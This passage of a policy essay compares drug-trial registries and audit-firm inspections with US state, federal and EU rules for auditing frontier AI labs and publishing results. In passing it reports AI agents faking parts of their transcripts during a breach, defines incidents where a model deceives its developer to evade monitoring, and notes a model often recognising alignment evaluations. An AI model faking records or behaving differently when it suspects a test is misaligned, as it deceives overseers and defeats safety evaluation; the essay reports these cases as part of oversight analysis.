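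0.73 × 0.37 + 0.27 × 0.15 ≈ 0.31

A reader who had the FDA's figures for only the published trials would therefore have estimated 0.37 instead of 0.31. But the articles reported larger effects than the FDA had found in the same trials, which raised the estimate to 0.41. Journals made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Roughly 60% of the exaggeration came from missing trials, and the rest came from how articles reported the published ones.

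Every drug still performed better than a placebo, but the journal articles exaggerated the benefit by 11% to 69%, depending on the drug. That variation would also have misled doctors who were choosing between drugs. The study can't show whether companies never submitted the missing trials or journals rejected them. It also covers only the drugs' benefits, while the main concern with AI models is harm.

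### Trial registration and how well it works

The main remedy is for companies to register each trial and its primary outcome in a public database before the trial begins. Readers can then see when a result is missing or when the company has switched to a more flattering outcome. Registration removes the uncertainty that protects silent firms in Dye's model, because outsiders know a result should exist.

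The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year, registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law then made registration compulsory for many trials and provided for a public database of basic results.

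Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15 trials, seven were reported accurately, six were not published, and two appeared only in a combined article that emphasised a positive finding. Journals therefore accurately reported 47% of the unfavourable trials, up from 11% for the older drugs by the same method.

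The journals still exaggerated the newer drugs' effect, but by 0.05 instead of 0.10. The remaining 0.05 disappears if the analysis includes only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. All eight trials that were missing or misleadingly reported concerned two of the four drugs, and the other two were both approved in 2013. With so few drugs, one company's publication policy can change the overall result considerably.

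Compliance with the registration rules has been uneven. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in accrued fines under the 2007 law. Many journals also kept publishing trials that companies had registered late or not at all. The follow-up can't prove that registration caused the improvement, because lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing companies to improve. But the surge after the editors' announcement suggests that a registry works better when people must register to get something they want, such as a published article.

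### Would a registry work for AI tests?

A lab can omit a test from its system card or emphasise a measure on which the model looks safe, just as a drug company can report its trials selectively. Outsiders can't calculate how much safer this makes AI models look, because they have nothing like the FDA's files to compare with the system cards. An auditor with access to a lab's full test records could make the comparison and publish the totals without revealing hazardous details.

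Labs could also register important tests before running them. Registering every test would be impractical because labs test models constantly during training. The FDA's rule covers only trials meant to support an application for approval, and labs could similarly register only the tests they plan to cite in a decision to release a model. A lab could still run a test privately first and register it only if the result looked good. To catch this, an auditor would need to check the registry against the lab's internal logs.

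A registry of AI tests would need more detail about effort than a registry of drug trials. A dangerous-capability test with too few attempts or poor tools is likely to miss a real danger, which helps the lab, whereas running a drug trial with too few patients hurts the company because the trial is likely to miss a real benefit. The lab would therefore have to register how many attempts the model would get, which tools it could use, how much computing power the testers would have, and what result would count as dangerous.

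Drug trials also have established designs and a clear main outcome, while AI tests change as models improve. A rigid registry could discourage staff from following up on unexpected results. Labs could record each change with its date and reason, so readers could judge whether it was sensible or just suited the lab.

Hazardous information is a smaller obstacle to registering a study than to publishing its full results, because a registry entry could state that a lab was testing whether a model can help with biological weapons without listing the test questions.

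### Inspections of American audit firms

An independent firm audits a company's accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects that firm. The nearest AI equivalent would be a body that inspects evaluators such as METR and Accenture. Brundage and colleagues propose creating one as a nonprofit, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

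Before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) existed, American audit firms reviewed one another, and each firm chose its own reviewer. In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after an unfavourable opinion. In December 2001, Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, which soon afterwards admitted shredding documents about its client Enron. Congress responded to this and other scandals by creating the PCAOB in 2002. It selects its own inspectors and collects fees from public companies to fund its work.

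Inspections became more independent, but the public lost some information. The old reviews gave an overall opinion of the firm and disclosed weaknesses in its quality controls, the systems meant to keep all its audits reliable. PCAOB reports give no overall opinion. They list serious faults in individual audits without naming the clients, but the law forbids the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

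The regulator itself chose some of the secrecy. *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a speech by a PCAOB board member, explains that the law left the form and content of the public reports mostly to the board. Early boards chose to include only limited categories of audit deficiencies and nothing about a firm's system of quality control.

Lennox and Pittman tested whether companies used these reports when choosing an auditor. Under the old system, audit firms with good reviews gained clients and those with bad reviews lost them. PCAOB reports had no such effect on market share. The researchers traced the old reviews' influence mainly to information the PCAOB withholds, and concluded that less was known about the quality of audit firms than before.

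Clients' choices are an imperfect measure, because a company might prefer a lenient auditor. Another study that Lennox and Pittman cite found that PCAOB reports, unlike the old reviews, helped identify firms whose clients had less reliable earnings figures. Aobdia's *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies* used findings that the PCAOB had withheld from the public, and found that firms with more quality-control deficiencies tended to do worse audits.

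Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November 2026 report suggest that AI evaluation could develop in the same way, with inspections improving without the public becoming better informed.

### What happens when the criticisms come out

The PCAOB initially withholds its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls, then publishes them if the firm doesn't fix the problems in time. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* examined 158 such disclosures from 2004 to 2012. Clients who dismissed a criticised firm, and firms that resigned, mostly did so within a year of the disclosure. Among the smaller firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, the number of published deficiencies affected whether a firm gave up its PCAOB registration.

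Publication may not have caused the departures. In *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018) controlled for existing trends in each firm's market share and found no evidence that clients reacted to the release. Firms that the PCAOB had criticised for poor management lost market share after the 12-month deadline but before publication, which suggests that clients already knew about the problems.

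They could have learned of the confidential findings legally, because audit firms may discuss them with clients' audit committees. A lab could likewise tell a large customer privately about an unfavourable audit. The customer could then protect itself, but the public would remain uninformed.

A study by Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor, found that published inspection reports also expose audit firms to litigation (University of Kansas, *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds*, 2020). The threat of a lawsuit may make a firm more careful, but it also gives the firm a reason to dispute every finding.

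Disputes over audits take place in private, which makes even the published results hard to interpret. In 2022 and 2023, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the latest fall was due to chance.

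Either the audits improved dramatically or the inspections became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them, and both steps are confidential. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that some findings disappeared this way but acknowledges that this is speculation. If labs could challenge an auditor's findings in private, readers would also struggle to tell whether fewer findings meant real improvement. METR largely avoids this problem by publishing its objections to both the original and the corrected version of a risk report.

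The PCAOB has not moved steadily towards openness. PCAOB (2024) adopted a new quality-control standard that added another non-public reporting form for audit firms. The standard was later delayed, and PCAOB (2026) was considering whether it imposed unnecessary costs.

### Bank examiners and the case for secrecy

According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, among American regulators with inspection powers, only the PCAOB is legally required to publish a report on each inspection. Bank regulators keep their examination findings confidential. When Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, it is therefore comparing them to inspectors whose findings the public rarely sees.

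One argument for this secrecy is that it makes people more candid. A bank employee may admit a weakness to an examiner more readily if the admission won't be published. The same could be true at an AI lab, where an evaluator depends on researchers to point out failed tests and awkward results. But candour requires confidentiality only for what individuals say, so an evaluator could still publish its conclusions about the lab.

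The other main argument for withholding results is that publishing them could cause panic. If an examiner announced that a bank might fail, depositors could rush to withdraw their money and make it fail. AI labs have no close equivalent. Customers who abandon a model after a bad audit may reduce the lab's revenue, but they don't make the model more dangerous. The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding technical details, but it seldom justifies withholding the fact that an auditor found a serious problem.

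Secrecy also harms the public less in banking, because examiners can demand changes. If an AI evaluator's findings are secret, a lab can ignore them without anyone outside noticing.

The PCAOB's rule is a compromise between secrecy and publication. The PCAOB says delaying publication avoids giving a misleading impression before a firm has had a chance to respond. The threat of publication gives the firm a reason to fix the problem. A similar term in an AI evaluator's contract could suit faults that a lab can repair, such as a gap in its monitoring or a way around a safety filter. The evaluator would report the fault privately and publish it if the lab did not fix it by the deadline.

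Twelve months would be far too long, though. METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and had published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 by September, so a year's delay could hide a problem until well after the lab had replaced the model. Some dangers also can't be undone, because a lab can't recall copies of a model's weights once it has released them, and fixing its own version doesn't protect anyone from those copies. The PCAOB's practice of never publishing problems that a firm has fixed would also keep other labs from learning about faults their own models might share.

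## What laws and public accords require to be audited and published

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US financial auditors, must by law publish a report on every inspection, while AI evaluators have mostly had to negotiate with labs for the right to publish anything. Illinois has passed the first US law requiring frontier labs to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028. California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it before passing their own laws.

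The table shows whether each law or accord requires an outside check, what standard the checker applies, who receives the full result, and what the public gets.

| Text | Status | Outside check | Standard | Who gets the full result | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | None | Nobody, as there is no audit | The lab's framework, summaries of its risk assessments, and the extent of outsiders' involvement |
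| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Not required | None | Nobody, as there is no audit | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Annual audit | Section 10 of the Act, including the lab's own framework | The lab | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary | The state sets criteria for auditors, not for labs | Not specified in SB 813 | Criteria for auditors; SB 813 creates no duty to publish findings |
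| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice a year, by a licensed verifier | The Act, and whether the lab's framework is adequate | A federal center | Aggregate findings |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | The code's rules for evaluating models | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

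### How California and New York dropped their audits

The three state laws share most of their definitions. They place their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

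California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but can lawfully report that none were. The framework must also describe how the company uses outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats the use of assessors as a policy each company sets for itself, not as a duty to have an audit.

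An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Several other California AI bills also lost their audit clauses. The committee's staff inferred from a joint letter by four trade groups that the obstacle was more a lack of rules about who may conduct audits and what standards auditors must apply than a lack of interest in them.

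As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have required an annual audit and a published report with redactions. The attorney general could see the unredacted report on request. For a first violation, fines could reach 5% of the computing cost of training a company's frontier models, and for later violations, 15%. The bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on such training, so the maximum fines would have been at least $5 million and $15 million.

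Legislators removed the audit requirement in an amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). They passed that version in June 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with its sponsor to replace much of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

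The replacement also dropped a record-keeping rule. Both 2025 versions required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Companies didn't have to publish the records, but an investigator could have used them to check the kinds of claims that Chaudhury found readers couldn't verify.

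The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee the law, can consider additional reporting or publication rules, according to MultiState. The department might therefore be able to restore some of the lost detail without new legislation.

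### What an Illinois auditor will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor checks compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10. The required audit doesn't cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, although some law firms describe it as covering the whole Act.

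An auditor still has a lot to examine under Section 10, which requires a lab to follow its published framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith.

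If a lab said its new model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, the auditor would check whether the lab had run the assessments its framework promised and applied its own threshold. If internal results contradicted the statement, the auditor could report a breach of the rule against misleading statements. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the biological tests or judge whether they were demanding enough.

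The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the lab has published under the Act. The Act doesn't mention running the lab's models or interviewing its staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a lab might reply that "materials" doesn't cover models or employees. The Act also doesn't specify an assurance level, so one lab's audit could be much deeper than another's.

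The report must state whether the lab has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the lab's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The auditor must list the people involved, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Readers should learn much more about how the auditor worked than they do from most AI evaluation reports.

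The Act sets no deadline for completing an audit, and the Illinois requirement to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. An audit early that year would have little compliance to examine, so the first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Rules on the auditor's independence

The Illinois Act bars a lab from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The lab may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. These rules about who may do the audit are considerably stricter than those in New York's original bill, which required only an "independent audit" that followed best practices.

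The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the lab would presumably count, but a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic is harder to classify. The report must describe the audit firm's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts team members have. The Act doesn't clearly require the report to disclose the firm's other business with the lab.

The lab also chooses its own auditor and can replace it the following year. In Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid produced unreliable reports despite a limit on how long they could serve one client. Illinois has no such limit, and no public body assigns auditors or repeats a sample of their work. The Act includes no penalty for careless auditors.

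Labs face modest penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues estimated a single AAL-2 audit would cost, so a large lab could easily afford to break the rule. But people would notice a missing report, because they will know that one is due each year. The lab couldn't pass for one with nothing to report, as silent firms can in Dye's model.

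### Illinois officials receive the redacted report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Both offices can also request access to the report, but the Act allows this only "with redactions". The lab must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

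Another clause exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report in either office's possession, so the drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one. But nothing in the Act obliges a lab to hand it over, so officials will ordinarily see the redacted text. A lab could volunteer the full report, or the attorney general might obtain it through a lawsuit.

The wording of New York's original bill supports this reading. Illinois's clause on access is almost identical, except that New York would have given its attorney general "the unredacted third party's report upon request". Illinois does, however, have stricter rules for choosing an auditor.

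A lab may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. Readers will at least know where something is missing, which they can't tell when a lab leaves evidence out of its risk report.

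The lab decides which redactions meet these criteria, and the officials who enforce them won't normally have read the redacted passages. The auditor will have read them, but the Act gives the auditor no right to publish separately or comment on the redactions, and it lets the lab impose confidentiality requirements. METR's contract with Anthropic is stronger because it lets METR publicly question redactions.

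The following year's audit could partly make up for this, because the redaction rules are in Section 10 and the next auditor could therefore check whether the lab had followed them. But any criticism would come a year late, in another report that the lab could redact.

Security is a weak reason for keeping the full audit report from the state. The same Act requires large developers to send the agency a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials must restrict access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them. They could handle an unredacted audit report the same way.

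### Incidents the public might not hear about

Illinois also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

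The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow this reporting duty is. No deaths or injuries were reported, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if the deception category applied. The agents did fake parts of their transcripts, and the exclusion for deception tests probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because ExploitGym tested hacking. But OpenAI could have argued that small tests of faked transcripts didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

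Even a reported incident might stay secret. Incident reports in Illinois are exempt from public-records requests, and the agency's annual report, due from 2029, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. New York uses the same definition of an incident and has a similar exemption. These rules help officials learn about dangerous failures but don't guarantee that the public will find out which company was involved.

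### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about the people who audit AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, SB 813, on 9 September. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

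Designated auditors may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on their findings, and the organisation they assess must not control their conclusions. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending auditors or ending their designation, sanctions that Illinois lacks. Grounds include conflicts of interest, poor records and misleading audit reports.

SB 813 states that no developer has to hire a designated auditor or undergo an audit. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Designated auditors must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding or governance, which gives outsiders a way to judge the auditors. They do not have to report what they found at particular companies, so outsiders cannot use the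 reports to judge the auditors' clients.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told the publication that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

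A California designation could help an auditor prove its competence in Illinois. But California's deadline for setting the designation criteria is the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so labs may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

### A federal draft with licensed verifiers

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Californian committee's analysis, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations, and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The verifiers would have access to unredacted materials, records and staff.

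Verifiers would check a lab's compliance and assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The center would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General or another federal agency. It could also suspend a verifier or revoke its licence.

The federal plan would give the government much more information than Illinois's law does, but the public might get less. The center would publish periodic summaries of aggregate findings, so readers might learn that some labs had weak safeguards without learning which ones. Illinois will require each large developer to publish its audit report, though with redactions. If Congress replaced state audits with the federal plan as drafted, customers and researchers could lose their best source for comparing companies.

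Illinois lets a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules also require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such condition. The federal audit requirements must be "substantially equivalent" to Illinois's or stricter, and the Illinois agency would have to decide whether a system that published only aggregate findings qualified. The condition would offer little protection if Congress overrode state law.

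Anthropic published its own proposal for federal rules in the same month. Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the lab's most capable models, and be able to question the lab. The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the lab's main claims. It could generally publish criticism, even of the lab's conduct during the review, as long as it protected confidential information.

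This is a better model for publication than Illinois's law, because the evaluator would report directly to the public. It would also give evaluators more freedom to publish than some of Anthropic's own contracts do. Four months later, Anthropic kept the right to veto what SecureBio published about biological and chemical risks.

### Europe's code and the Paris Call

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign the chapter must run their own tests of these models and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them.

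A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the company searches properly but finds no qualified evaluator, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it could also make companies less interested in helping new ones get started.

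The company reports its results to the EU's AI Office. It must publish summaries of its safety framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information or details that would weaken its safeguards. Under the code, as under the American federal draft, a public authority receives more information than the public does. The code requires evaluations of models, but not a general audit of whether the company keeps its promises.

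The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is much weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits. A company could probably keep the testing promise without changing anything, since it can decide for itself when a test is appropriate.

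### Government tests with unpublished results

Governments also test frontier models themselves. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the government can get access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that it is a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

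These tests could affect a release much more than a private evaluator's report would. But in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without seeing the rules, outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether officials treat companies equally.

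Because the framework's confidentiality terms are unpublished, outsiders also can't tell whether a lab that hasn't published the government's findings is free to do so. Publishing the terms would make this clear without exposing any dangerous test results.

The UK AI Security Institute has been more open. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is a reason to be cautious about the model's good behaviour in tests. The institute had also reported the Claude Mythos 5 incident in August, even though its own decision to allow internet access was open to criticism.

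Details that would help an attacker should stay secret, but the British examples show that a public body can publish conclusions about a model's behaviour, and even its own mistakes, without revealing those details.

### Objections to compulsory audits

A lab writes the framework that its Illinois auditor will check, so it could make the audit easier by promising little. The Act may encourage this, because a lab that breaks its own framework can be fined. For example, a lab could set a very high threshold for biological danger, follow all its written procedures, and get a clean report.

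The Act limits this problem by requiring frameworks to cover all ten subjects and labs to publish a justification for material changes within 30 days. Outsiders can read a framework and criticise a weak threshold, but they can't see whether staff follow the framework. An auditor could check this, for example by verifying Google DeepMind's statement that it has fully implemented its framework.

Legislators could also require frameworks to be more specific. New York's original bill required compliance rules specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The federal draft goes further by requiring verifiers to assess whether the framework itself is adequate. That judgment is more valuable than a compliance check but harder to make consistently without agreed standards.

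A second objection is that there are too few people to do the audits and no standards for them to follow. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups have called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for frontier AI. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

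The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase in audits, as Illinois has done. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) estimates that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. Few companies are large enough to need an audit. Waiting for a mature profession before requiring any audits might mean waiting indefinitely, because firms have little reason to train auditors nobody has to hire. But if auditors are still scarce in 2028, labs may turn to large consultancies that also want to sell the labs' models.

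Cost is a weaker objection for these companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share at the largest labs. The staff time spent collecting records and answering questions could be a greater burden, especially if several states demanded separate audits. TechNet has warned about conflicting rules, pointing to other proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. States can reduce duplication by accepting one another's audits. California's law already directs its agency to accept audits done for similar rules where practicable.

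Labs also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Illinois lets labs require auditors to work on site, sign confidentiality agreements, and accept limits on taking notes or copying documents. Any audit working papers that reach the state are exempt from public-records requests. These protections could make the audit worse, because an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to explain a finding months later, and a second auditor would have little to re-check. Labs could instead store the auditor's notes securely on their own premises, where the auditor and a later reviewer could consult them.
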